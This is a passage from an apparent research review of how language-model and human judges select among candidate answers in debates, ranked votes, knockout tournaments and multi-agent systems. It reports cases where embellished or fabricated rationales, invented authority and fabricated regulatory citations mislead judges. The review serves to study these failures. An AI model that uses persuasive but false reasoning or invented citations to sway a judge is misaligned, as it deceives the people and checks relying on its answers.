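| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result is statistically significant. The verbose style has the largest estimate, but the differences between the styles could easily be due to chance. The verbose side also offered more evidence, so some judges who moved toward it may have been responding reasonably.

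The styles may not help both speakers equally. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9 percent of the time when that speaker used one of the styles and 49.7 percent when the second speaker did. The combined shift of 8.6 points is half of this difference. In the plain debates, 70.8 percent of judges chose the first speaker. Compared with plain debates, judges were therefore no more likely to choose the first speaker when that speaker used a style, but they were less likely to when the second speaker used one. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this pattern may be due to chance.

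Liu and colleagues also used language models as judges to select the debates. They showed each version to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and kept it only if it moved at least one model toward the embellished side and none away from it. In the published verdicts, the models identified the culprit 54 percent of the time in the plain debates, 78 percent when the true side was embellished and 28 percent when the false side was. In one story, five of the six models identified the culprit in the plain debate, but all six accused the innocent suspect in a version that added jargon to the false side. Because the debates were chosen for their effect on the models, these figures show that such shifts are possible but not how common they are. The selection may also have inflated the effect on people.

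### What a reply can correct

When Liu and colleagues altered one side's turns, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not object to a fallacy or answer the additional reason. An opponent that could respond to the altered turns might have reduced the effect.

Other results suggest that replies help judges less than one might expect. Kenton and colleagues shortened their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change in the judges' accuracy. The debaters wrote at the same time, so a one-round debate contained two opening arguments and no replies. Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and that GPT-3.5 became considerably less accurate when the debate continued. Much of debate's advantage over a single adviser may therefore come from showing the judge a case for each answer. A selector that compares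 two candidates with full rationales already has that advantage.

A reply can still supply evidence that the other side left out. Khan and colleagues examined the 161 wrong verdicts by their human judges. When a single adviser had misled the judge, the most common cause was that the judge had failed to get the adviser to reveal key evidence (74 percent of cases). In a debate, the opponent can present that evidence without being asked, and judges were wrong 12 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent with a single adviser. But in 67 percent of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had used the evidence poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations. In 26 percent, that debater had not responded adequately to the other side's arguments, and in 25 percent, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked important evidence.

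The judge's accuracy also depends on what it can verify. Khan and colleagues compared debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. The language-model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The debaters' own prose therefore helped the false side, even though an opponent could challenge it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

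In the debate about Qatar, the opponent could point out the false step, but that wouldn't prove it false. A judge that doesn't know the geography would then have two confident claims that contradict each other.

Recognising a persuasive style is not enough to judge correctly either, because distrusting the side that uses it helps only when that side is wrong. In the detective debates, 88 of the 297 people who read an altered version correctly identified the embellished side after giving their verdict. They had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else, though some may simply have called the side they had already rejected biased. But they were no better at identifying the culprit (52 percent compared with 51 percent).

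Attention to decisive evidence may be more useful. In one story, a guest named Fiona stole a diamond necklace, and her pointed heels could have left marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect was a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Among the judges who explained their decision, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence identified Fiona, but only 4 of the other 16 did. One judge accused the colonel because his pockets seemed better evidence of opportunity than the marks in the carpet. In that debate, the side accusing the colonel had the additional reason. In another story, however, judges who relied on physical evidence were slightly less accurate than the rest.

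All of these debates also guaranteed that one side would defend the correct answer. A system that draws its debaters from a pool of candidates cannot guarantee this. If six of eight candidates give the same wrong answer, two candidates drawn at random will both defend it 54 percent of the time, and neither will have an incentive to expose the error.

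## Ranking many candidates when the correct answer is outnumbered

A selecting model can read and rank every candidate in the pool instead of choosing between two debaters. A correct answer can then win even if only one or two candidates gave it. Ji and colleagues tested this arrangement on more than 16,000 questions. They also ran medical experiments in which a judge chose after agents had shared their answers or evidence.

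### Five agents on medical questions

The medical experiments used 2,450 questions from MedXpertQA, a benchmark of expert-level medical reasoning, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every role. Ji and colleagues compared four protocols and ran each one three times on every question:

- A single agent answered alone.
- Five agents answered independently, and a majority vote decided.
- In the open committee, five agents answered, read one another's answers, evidence and confidence scores, and answered again. A final judge read the responses from both rounds, without labels showing which round each came from.
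- For the anonymous evidence board, a program collected the evidence from five independent responses. The final judge read it without the agents' names, a count of their answers or explicit links between the evidence and the answer options.

| Protocol | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39.9% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote | 41.1% | 5.0 |
| Open committee | 42.2% | 10.7 |
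| Evidence board | 41.9% | 6.1 |

The committee's lead over the vote was small but statistically significant, while the evidence board's lead could be due to chance. Oracle accuracy, based on the five initial responses, was about 55 percent, 13 to 14 percentage points higher than that of the three multi-agent protocols.

Longer discussion did not consistently improve accuracy in a separate experiment with four communication layouts, such as a ring in which each agent hears only its two neighbours. Under the usual stopping rule, more than 90 percent of runs ended after one round. Forcing the agents through six rounds used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single agent.

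Ji and colleagues then looked at the runs in which the most common initial answer was wrong and a less common one was correct. The committee reported that wrong answer in 73.25 percent of these runs, and the evidence board did so in 59.61 percent.

These figures do not separate the effect of popularity from that of persuasive content, because an answer with more supporters also had more arguments in its favour. The popular wrong answer won less often with the evidence board, which hid the vote count, so popularity may have had some influence. But the board also left out the second round and the links between evidence and answers. And four agents that favour Dubai would probably still contribute more evidence for it than one agent would for Doha.

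### How reliably a judge ranks eight rationales

To study the judge without any discussion, Ji and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer each question at least 16 times independently, and drew pools of eight candidates from the stored responses. In a separate call, the same model ranked the eight. The judge saw the question, the answer options and the rationales in random order, but not the answers that the candidates had selected. (It could probably infer many of them from the rationales.)

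The main analysis covers 15,336 questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, MedXpertQA, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MuSR (long puzzles such as murder mysteries). It measures the judge by rank AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct candidate above a randomly chosen wrong one. A random order would average 0.5. If two of the eight candidates are correct and the judge ranks them first and fourth, the first is above all six wrong candidates and the fourth is above four of them. The judge has then ordered 10 of the 12 correct-wrong pairs correctly, for a rank AUC of 0.83.

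The judge's rank AUC was 0.91 on MMLU-Pro and 0.84 on GPQA. But it depended heavily on what Ji and colleagues call availability, the share of all the stored responses to a question that were correct. Among the questions with the lowest availability, the rank AUC fell below 0.5, so the judge ranked wrong candidates above correct ones more often than the reverse. It then rose steeply, and the fitted curve completed half of its rise above chance at an availability of only 14.7 percent. (The curve cannot go below 0.5 by construction, so it misses the below-chance rankings.)

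One possible reason is that the judge favours the most common conclusion. When correct responses are rare, a typical mixed pool has one correct rationale and seven wrong ones, so such a judge would rank the correct one low. Ji and colleagues tested this on 12,184 questions with pools that always held two correct and six wrong candidates. The rank AUC still rose with availability, and the curve reached its halfway point at 12.2 percent availability. The number of correct rationales in the pool therefore cannot explain why the judge ranks candidates so much worse on some questions than on others.

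The control does not fully rule out popularity as an explanation, because it fixes the number of wrong candidates but not how much they agree. Six wrong rationales may all argue for Dubai, or they may be split between Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Sharjah. If wrong candidates agree more often on questions where correct answers are rare, the judge would see a majority for one wrong answer on those questions. The control also does not account for the judge's own lack of knowledge, since the judge was the same model that seldom answered these questions correctly. Below-chance ranking is therefore expected if persuasive wrong reasoning misled the judge, but it does not prove that this happened.

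A judge's preference for its own writing is not the main cause either. When Mimo v2.5, a model from Xiaomi, ranked DeepSeek's candidates, its reliability rose with availability in much the same way. Changing the generator made a bigger difference. DeepSeek ranked Mimo's candidates with an average rank AUC of 0.85 whether or not Mimo had reasoned before answering. But a curve based on availability explained 93 percent of the variation in rank AUC between groups of questions when Mimo had reasoned, and only 2 percent when it had not. Perhaps a model that answers without reasoning makes careless mistakes, which a judge that reasons can spot even when most of the candidates contain them.

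Judges that read one solution at a time also do worse on hard questions. In *Variation in Verification*, 15 models accepted fewer of the correct solutions as problems became harder, often because they had made a mistake while solving the problem themselves. Their ability to reject wrong solutions did not change consistently with difficulty. On hard logic and science questions, they were less accurate than random guessing.

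Ranking performance also depends on the task. In pools with two correct and six wrong candidates, DeepSeek's rank AUC for its own candidates was 0.86 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.56 on MuSR. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the curve for pools without a fixed composition reached its halfway point at an availability of 28.6 percent, about twice that in the main analysis. A judge's score on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will rank candidates on another.

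### What the answers and the rationales contribute

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues varied what the judge could read. They used 713 pools in which wrong candidates outnumbered correct ones, and had DeepSeek rank the candidates in each pool under five conditions.

| What the judge saw | Rank AUC |
|---|---|
| Answers and rationales | 0.684 |
| Answers only | 0.654 |
| Rationales only | 0.655 |
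| Answers swapped between candidates | 0.568 |
| Rationales swapped between candidates | 0.482 |

The judge ranked the candidates almost as well when it saw only their answers as when it also saw their rationales. It presumably worked out its own answer and ranked matching candidates higher. Adding the rationales raised the rank AUC by 0.03, which may be noise. There is no sign that reading the rationales, most of them wrong, made the judge worse on average.

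The swaps show that the rationales still influenced the ranking. After a swap, the answer "Doha" might be paired with the rationale for "Dubai". The judge's rank AUC fell from about 0.65 to chance level, whereas a judge that ignored the rationales would have kept the same score. Swapping the rationales lowered the rank AUC by 0.173 and swapping the answers lowered it by 0.086, each compared with the matching condition in which the judge saw only rationales or only answers.

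However, a swapped rationale often contradicts the answer it accompanies, which is a good reason for a judge to rank that candidate lower. The experiment shows that the judge uses rationales, but none of the five conditions tested whether making a wrong rationale more detailed, with everything else the same, would raise the candidate's rank.

The scores are also lower than they would be on ordinary questions, because Ji and colleagues chose difficult cases from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They detected no effect of swapping on the questions with the lowest availability. The correct answer was not always less popular than a wrong one. For example, if the correct answer is Doha, a pool with three votes for Doha, two each for Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and one for Sharjah qualifies for the test, although Doha would win the vote.

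### Weighting votes by rank

A system can combine the judge's ranking with the vote. Ji and colleagues tested a weighted vote in which the candidate at rank *i* of *k* has a vote worth (*k* − *i*)^*t*, with the top candidate at rank 0. The exponent *t* sets how much the ranking counts, and *t* = 0 gives an ordinary majority vote. With eight candidates and *t* = 2, the votes are worth 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. At *t* = 5, the top candidate's vote is worth 32,768 and the other seven add up to 29,008, so the top candidate's answer always wins.

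Suppose the judge ranks two "Doha" candidates first, five "Dubai" candidates below them and one "Abu Dhabi" candidate last. At *t* = 2, Doha, the correct answer, wins with 64 + 49 = 113 points to Dubai's 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 90. At *t* = 1, Dubai would win by 20 points to 15.

The same rule can also limit the damage when a detailed wrong answer misleads the judge. Suppose the judge ranks one "Dubai" chain first, followed by five "Doha" candidates and two "Abu Dhabi" ones. At *t* = 2, Dubai has 64 points and Doha has 135. The table shows which answer the system reports in each case.

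| Ranking, from best to worst | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 4 | *t* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Doha, 5 Dubai, 1 Abu Dhabi | Dubai | Dubai | Doha | Doha | Doha |
| 1 Dubai, 5 Doha, 2 Abu Dhabi | Doha | Doha | Doha | Doha | Dubai |

This protection depends on the size of the pool. With four candidates and *t* = 2, the top vote is worth 16 and the other three add up to 14, so the judge's favourite wins no matter how the others vote.

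*Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) already applies ranked voting to language models' answers, using methods such as the Borda count, in which an answer earns more points the higher it stands on each list. The model that answers the question ranks several answers in each response, without a separate judge.

Ji and colleagues applied their rule to five fixed pools of eight candidates for each of 16,278 questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. The judge that saw only the rationales ranked the candidates.

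| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.53% |
| Majority vote (*t* = 0) | 63.82% |
| Combined rule (*t* = 2 to 4) | 70.82–70.95% |
| Top-ranked candidate (*t* = 5) | 69.04% |

Replacing the judge's order with a random one reduced the accuracy of the top-ranked candidate to 42.47 percent, so the gain over the vote came from the judge's ranking. The judge's top-ranked candidate was more accurate than the vote on every benchmark, by margins ranging from 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro to 10.6 points on MuSR. The combined rule added almost 2 points overall, probably because the vote can correct a judge that puts a wrong candidate first.

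The best exponent varied between benchmarks and between pairs of models. Ji and colleagues compared the exponents on the same questions they used to report accuracy, so a lucky choice of exponent could have raised the reported figures, but the results for *t* = 2 to 4 are too similar for this to have mattered much. They recommend that developers choose a rule using separate test questions.

Two features of the experiment may have increased the judge's advantage over the vote. The judge reasoned before it ranked the candidates, so part of the gain may come from attempting the question again rather than from weighing the rationales. To vary the rationales, the prompt also asked the generator to consider a different answer option each time, which it could reject. This may have produced more wrong answers than ordinary prompts would, making the vote less accurate.

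### When voting does better

Whether the judge improves on the vote depends on how common the correct answer is. The next table compares the top-ranked candidate with the majority vote in pools of eight, grouped by the share of each question's stored responses that were correct.

| Share of responses that were correct | Top-ranked candidate compared with majority vote |
|---|---|
| Above 0, below 12.5% | +6.0 points |
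| 12.5% to 62.5% | +7.9 points |
| Above 62.5%, below 100% | −3.2 points |

The first row shows a gain even though the judge's ranking was least reliable where correct responses were rarest. The vote is almost always wrong on such questions, so the judge could hardly do worse. A candidate picked at random would be right up to 12.5 percent of the time, so the 6-point gain is weak evidence that the judge recognised correct answers.

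Pools of six candidates provide better evidence. When exactly one of the six was correct, the top-ranked candidate was more accurate than the vote by 40.1 points. The judge must therefore have ranked the correct candidate first at least 40 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a random pick. Some of these pools come from questions that the generator often answered correctly, and contained only one correct candidate by chance. In such cases, the judge can apparently pick the correct answer even when it is outnumbered, though it may still fail on questions that the generator almost never gets right.

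When at least a quarter of the candidates were correct, the vote was more accurate than the judge, by 4.0 points in pools of six and 8.2 points in pools of sixteen. In these pools, the judge had more opportunities to overturn a correct vote by ranking a wrong candidate first.

The advantage of the top-ranked candidate over the vote also shrank as pools grew, from 13.5 points with two candidates to 0.75 points with fourteen and −0.3 points with sixteen. The last two figures are compatible with no difference. When two candidates disagree, the vote is a tie, which is broken at random, so the whole gain with two candidates comes from the judge's choice between their rationales. In larger pools, the correct answer has more chances to collect votes. The comparison does not include the combined rule, which might have kept an advantage in larger pools.

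More candidates help the vote only if the generator is right often enough. When Mimo wrote sixteen candidates per question without reasoning, the vote was right 20.3 percent of the time and DeepSeek's top-ranked candidate was right 57.7 percent of the time. When Mimo reasoned first, the vote was right on 61.8 percent of the same questions and the top-ranked candidate on 64.8 percent. DeepSeek reasoned in both cases, so much of its 37.4-point lead over the first vote may come from solving the problems better than Mimo did without reasoning.

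### A judge that can overturn a two-to-one vote

With three candidates, an outnumbered correct answer has a single supporter. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions from six benchmarks and debate them for two rounds. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, or 25.5 percent. Majority vote scored 74.3 percent overall. A selector that always recognised a correct lone agent would have scored 84.3 percent.

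GPT-4o then read the complete debates and could overturn the vote. It switched to a correct lone agent 70 times and to a wrong one 94 times, which He and colleagues count as a net loss of 1.37 points. The loss may be smaller, because they treat the majority as correct whenever the lone agent was wrong. In some of those cases both answers may have been wrong, so switching would not have lowered accuracy.

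He and colleagues attribute the result to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models. This could explain why the judge left 105 wrong majorities in place, but not the 94 harmful changes, in which GPT-4o rejected the answer that two of the three models supported. A wrong but convincing argument from the third model could explain those changes, although the experiment did not test this.

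He and colleagues also trained a small statistical classifier to decide when to overturn the vote. It used features of the debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the lone agent kept its position, along with GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments. The classifier made 39 correct changes and 9 wrong ones, a net gain of 1.71 points. They chose its threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they report, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. In six of the nine wrong changes, the lone agent was clearly wrong but behaved like one that was right, in that it kept its position, seemed to offer new arguments or sounded confident. A well-defended wrong answer can therefore also mislead a classifier that relies on signs of good reasoning.

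Letting a judge overturn a vote improves accuracy only if the judge corrects more wrong majorities than it overturns right ones. Let *r* be the share of correct minorities that the judge restores, *f* the share of correct majorities that it overturns, and *m* the share of split votes in which the minority is right. Accuracy improves only if *mr* > (1 − *m*)*f*, or equivalently *m* > *f*/(*r* + *f*). By He and colleagues' counts, GPT-4o restored 40 percent of correct minorities and overturned 18 percent of correct majorities. To improve accuracy at those rates, it needed the minority to be right in more than 31 percent of splits, but the minority was right in 25.5 percent.

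This threshold can differ greatly between tasks. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* reports that, on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, a language-model judge chose the correct answer in 73 percent of cases where a minority was right and 83 percent where the majority was right. At those rates, the judge outperforms majority voting if the minority is right more than 19 percent of the time. On the easier GSM8K mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer in 90 percent of cases where the majority was right but only 7 percent where a minority was right, which raises the threshold to 61 percent.

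## Problem-solving systems that passed over a correct answer

In many of the experiments above, researchers supplied the misleading argument or assigned a model to defend it. In a complete problem-solving system, the wrong candidates and their rationales come from models that were trying to answer correctly. Results from such systems can show how often a selector passes over a correct answer in ordinary use, but they show less about why, because nobody controls what the rationales contain.

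### Twenty-nine attempts at a puzzle

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid in at most two guesses. Several rules often fit all the examples but give different results on the new grid.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that completed 72.9 percent of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This was the highest verified score when the organisers announced it in February 2026. The solver makes up to 29 independent attempts at each grid, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In eight attempts the models get the grids as text, in ten they get an image, and in eleven they write a program that applies the puzzle's rule. If the first eight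 attempts agree strongly, the solver skips the rest to save money.

Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each receives a single prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens containing the puzzle and every candidate's full reasoning and proposed grid. It then picks the two grids most likely to be correct. A first choice is worth two points and a second choice one, and the two grids with the most points become the solver's guesses. The prompt includes a warning that the new grid often introduces something the examples lacked, but it has no instruction on whether to prefer common or rare answers. A judge may also combine parts of several candidates into a grid that none of them proposed.

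Land had tried two other kinds of judge. One scored candidates by whether their reasoning looked logically consistent, and it failed because a candidate could reason consistently from a rule that fitted the examples but not the new grid. A reader who checks only whether each step of the Dubai chain follows from the last has the same weakness. The other judge looked for themes that recurred across candidates, which favoured the majority. Land gives no figures for either.

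The detailed results come from the benchmark's public set, which has 120 puzzles and 167 grids to complete.

| Outcome | Grids |
|---|---|
| Solved with a correct candidate | 127 |
| Solved by combining wrong candidates | 1 |
| Correct candidate available but not chosen | 17 |
| Unsolved, with no correct candidate | 22 |

A majority vote that guessed the two most common grids would have solved 120 and passed over 24 correct answers among the same candidates, compared with 17 for the judges. In all seven additional grids that the judges solved, the correct answer was not the most common one.

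In one of these cases, twelve candidates proposed the same wrong grid, eight proposed another wrong grid, and only one was correct. The judges found that most candidates agreed on the main rule, stamping a pattern at marked places, but that the examples did not settle what happens at the edge of the grid. They used one guess for each possibility. A selector limited to one answer could not have done this.

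### The 17 rejected answers

In one of the 17 selection failures, the examples show water flowing downward. The grid to be completed also has walls that block the flow, but none of the examples have walls. Most candidates applied the simple rule from the examples, while a few handled the walls correctly. According to the judge's explanation, most of the 29 attempts had reached the same rule and grid, and the judge had discarded the outliers.

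The simple rule fits every example, so a judge could check the majority's reasoning against all of them and find nothing wrong. The majority mistakenly assumed that the walls made no difference, and a judge could not detect this error from the examples.

Land saw a similar pattern in several of the 17 cases. The new grid introduced something that the examples left ambiguous, and the judge tended to favour the majority's interpretation because it was popular, not because the reasoning behind it was detailed.

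Popularity does not clearly explain another failure, on a task in which a line moves like a rope. The judge recognised that the examples did not show what happens when the returning line reaches a pole's column. One candidate continued the line past the column, and another straightened it. The judge compared the two and chose wrongly, but it may have lacked the information to decide.

Following the majority is often sensible in this system. On 37 grids, the first eight candidates agreed strongly enough for the solver to stop early, and it solved 36 of those grids correctly. On the other grid, every candidate assumed that a legend matching symbols to colours worked as it had in the examples, but this grid required the reverse. This was not a selection failure, because there was no correct candidate to select.

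The solver's design also makes it hard to separate the effect of a grid's popularity on the judge from the effect of the rationales. The prompt lists identical grids separately, each with its own reasoning, so a grid proposed by 20 candidates comes with 20 explanations. The judge's explanation of its choice cannot establish which mattered more, because models sometimes decide on an answer before they write their reasons, as Batra and colleagues found among debating agents.

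Land mentions that the judges may favour longer reasoning, and the solver does nothing to counter this. Land did not test for this preference by having the same judges choose among the grids with the reasoning removed. A persuasive rationale may have contributed to some of the 17 failures, but the results do not show that it contributed to any particular one. The count is also uncertain because it comes from a single run on a public set that Land had used to tune the solver.

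### Knockout tournaments

A selector can compare candidates two at a time. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, arranged them in a knockout tournament, in which the last remaining candidate supplies the answer. Five verifiers, all copies of one model, decide each match. They have different instructions, such as to compare the two solutions on logical soundness or domain knowledge. Each verifier reads both solutions in full, unlike in methods that show a judge only the point where two lines of reasoning diverge.

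Every verifier compares the two solutions twice, once in each order. If its two verdicts disagree, the system assigns its vote at random. A verifier may also favor neither solution. The solution with more votes wins the match, and the system breaks ties at random.

One competition problem asks for the number of ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations as different. One solution fixed the position of the 7, found 8 arrangements and stopped. The other multiplied the 8 arrangements by the seven possible positions and got the correct answer, 56. Both solutions showed their steps in similar detail. Four verifiers preferred the correct solution, and the fifth, which checked units, had no preference.

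Guan and Du separated selection failures from problems where the generator produced no correct candidate. The table shows their results with 16 candidates per problem. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, the questions from Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice, and the chess task is to name a legal square that completes a move. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and covers only problems with a correct candidate.

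| Task | Generator | No correct candidate | Selection failure | Available correct answers passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 0% | 0 of 149 |
| AIME | GPT-5.2 | 13.3% | 1.3% | 2 of 130 |
| HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.4% | 6.5% | 6 of 61 |
| HMMT | GPT-5.2 | 57.0% | 1.1% | 1 of 40 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3% | 13.7% | 41 of 197 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 12.7% | 38 of 84 |
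| Chess | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 0% | 0 of 299 |
| Chess | GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 8.7% | 26 of 243 |

With GPT-5.2 on HMMT, 57.0 percent of the problems had no correct candidate, and only one problem (1.1 percent) was a selection failure. This setting is not typical. On Humanity's Last Exam, the tournament passed over 45 percent of the correct answers that GPT-5.2 had supplied, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

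A knockout tournament also puts a correct answer at a disadvantage when few candidates reach it. When a correct solution met an incorrect one, the verifiers preferred the correct one in 78 to 92 percent of matches, depending on the task and generator. The lowest rate was for GPT-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam. A lone correct candidate among 16 has to win four matches in a row. If the matches are independent, it would win the tournament only 38 percent of the time at the lowest rate (0.784) and 73 percent at the highest (0.923). These figures are rough because opponents that survive to the later rounds may be more convincing than average.

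Guan and Du examined the selection failures and found two recurring causes. In some matches, the verifiers disagreed and a narrow majority favoured the wrong solution. In others, the correct candidate lost to a strong opponent early. The second cause seems to matter little overall, because five random redraws of the bracket changed the scores only slightly. The first doesn't explain why most of the verifiers preferred a wrong solution, so detailed reasoning may or may not have played a part.

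Accuracy was much lower when the verifiers were asked a general question. In a comparison with eight candidates per problem, Guan and Du collected five separate answers to the question of which solution was better, instead of giving the verifiers the five specific instructions. With GPT-5.2 as the generator, accuracy fell from 82.7 to 69.3 percent on AIME and from 39.8 to 31.2 percent on HMMT. Only the judging had changed, so the loss arose in selection. A general question may leave verifiers freer to reward presentation, but Guan and Du did not test this. They suggest that specific instructions make the verifiers' errors less alike.

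Another experiment by Guan and Du gives indirect evidence about the effect of length. They added a sixth verifier that preferred concise solutions. When its vote had three times the normal weight, the selected AIME solutions became 13 percent shorter with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16 percent shorter with GPT-5.2. Accuracy on the two mathematics competitions fell by at most three problems at every weight they tried. If long wrong solutions had often been winning because of their length, favouring short ones should have raised accuracy, and they report no such gain. However, the verifiers made few selection failures on these competitions in the 16-candidate runs, so there may have been little room for improvement.

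### Wrong details added while combining answers

A system that merges candidate answers can spoil a correct one without choosing a wrong one. *Dynamic Coordination Strategy Selection for Enterprise Multi-Agent Systems* (Tuan, 2026) compared a single agent with three ways of coordinating several agents on 30 business tasks. Under consensus, agents proposed answers independently and the system adopted a shared or majority recommendation. Under debate, an arbiter decided between opposing positions. Under synthesis, the system combined several proposals into one response. Each of four models did every task three times under each of the four conditions. One of Anthropic's Sonnet models graded the 1,440 responses against a fixed rubric, so the results below are a model's judgements.

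On the tasks that involved checking a case against set rules, the single agent had the highest average score with all four models, although Tuan had predicted that consensus would work best. The differences between the four conditions were statistically significant for only one model, Google's Gemma. Of the 216 coordinated responses on these tasks, 62 scored at least 0.05 below the matching single-agent response, on a scale from 0 to 1.

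The grader flagged incorrect regulatory citations in all 62 of these responses. In 32 of them, it also found a required obligation missing or misstated. Twenty-three of the 62 (37 percent) were at least 1.5 times as long as the single agent's answer, and synthesis produced 20 of those 23.

One task was to state what a Vietnamese bank must do when a customer deposits 450 million dong in cash. The rubric required the response to recognise that this exceeds the 400 million reporting threshold and to list the resulting duties. The worst coordinated responses usually got the threshold right and identified the main duties, but they lost marks for additions such as foreign sanctions lists, broad references to rules against illicit financing, and claims about penalties. In four such cases, the coordinated response scored between 0.20 and 0.40, while the single agent scored 1.00.

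These errors resemble the fabricated citations that misled judges in paired comparisons, but they are not clearly selection failures. Tuan did not report whether any agent's proposal was free of the wrong citations. The results also do not show whether the citations came from the agents or first appeared when the system combined their proposals.

The 100 percent figure is also hard to interpret because Tuan coded citations only in the 62 responses that had become worse, so there is no rate for the other 154 coordinated responses. If the grader would have flagged most of those too, incorrect citations would not explain why the 62 did worse. The category also includes citations that the grader considered unsupported, so some may have been accurate but missing from the rubric.

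A second grader, GPT-5.1, rescored a third of the responses. Its scores correlated only moderately with Sonnet's (0.40). On the rule-checking tasks, it gave the single agent the highest average with three of the four models, but it scored consensus highest with OpenAI's own model. The second grading supports the finding that coordination often harmed these responses, but it did not check the count of incorrect citations.

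When the task was to weigh conflicting goals, 33 coordinated responses were worse than the single agent's by the same standard. Their most common weakness was too few figures, such as benchmarks and target thresholds, rather than extra material.

### How many failures come from the rationale

Selection failures occurred on 10 percent of the grids in Land's public run. In the tournament study, they occurred in 114 of 1,686 problem attempts, or about 7 percent, and ranged from 0 to 13.7 percent across the eight settings. Land's solver had two guesses at each grid, and a system with only one would probably have failed more often.

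In both studies, most errors occurred because no candidate was correct. This was true of 22 of Land's 39 unsolved grids and 483 of the 597 errors in the tournaments. A better selector could therefore have prevented at most 44 percent of the errors in the first study and 19 percent in the second.

Neither study traced any selection failure to a detailed but incorrect rationale. Land attributes several failures to popularity, while Guan and Du describe how the votes were distributed. Neither study compared the selector's choices with and without the rationales, so their results cannot rule out such failures.

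Land has published the complete prompts, reasoning and judges' responses from the public run, so other researchers could compare the judges' choices on the 17 failures with and without the reasoning. They would need to run each version many times, because the choices can vary by chance.

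## Why a detailed wrong answer can win

Controlled tests have shown that a rationale can change a judge's verdict, and tests of complete systems have shown that selectors pass over correct answers. Few experiments show both. The table compares eight studies by the judge's strength, where the rationales came from, whether the judge had a rival answer to consider, and whether the researchers isolated the effect of the rationale.

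| Study | Judge | Rationale | Rival answer | Causal test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Seven weak and three strong models | Natural | None | Yes | Weak judges accepted more wrong answers; strong ones did so mainly when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning |
| Cai and colleagues | 14 models of varying strength | Natural and persuasive | None | Yes | 12 judges accepted more wrong answers |
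| *Not All Flips Are Conformity* | Three models acting as debaters | Written to support a wrong answer | The agent's own | Yes | Agents adopted the wrong answer 17 to 31 points more often |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Chosen for persuasiveness | In debates only | Yes, of persuasiveness | Accuracy fell with a single adviser and rose in debates |
| Yin and colleagues | Three models from 2026 | Built to mislead | A plainer correct answer | No | With fabricated authority, the wrong answer won 21 to 49 percent of the time |
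| Ji and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Natural | Seven others | Not of detail | Ranking fell below chance where correct answers were rarest |
| Zhang and colleagues | One judge | Natural | Three others | No | 3 of 30 questions right, against 6 for majority vote |
| Land | GPT-5.2 | Natural | Up to 28 others | No | 17 available correct answers passed over |

The studies with natural rivals did not test whether the same wrong answer would have lost with a shorter rationale. The single-peer experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* comes closest to testing this, because its agents had a correct answer to compare with the peer's wrong one. But those agents were debaters, not selectors, and the rationales were not natural.

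A poor selection score reveals little about its cause. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a judge had full authority over four candidates for each of 30 HotpotQA questions. It returned exactly correct answers to 3 questions, compared with 6 for majority vote and 4 for always taking the first candidate. With so few questions, these differences could be chance. Even if they are real, the judge may have been misled by well-written reasoning or may just have lacked the knowledge to answer the questions.

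Strong judges resist better on average, but the most capable ones in the study by Tu and colleagues still accepted most of the wrong answers that DeepSeek-V3.1 argued for. Whether the rationale was written to persuade seems to matter less. The judges tested by Cai and colleagues disagreed on which of the 41 persuasion techniques worked best, scoring 0.14 to 0.16 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 is poor. A selector therefore has no obvious persuasive style to learn to distrust.

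### When detail is evidence

Favouring the more detailed answer can be rational. If correct answers are detailed more often than wrong ones, detail is evidence of correctness, and the evidence is stronger when the difference is larger.

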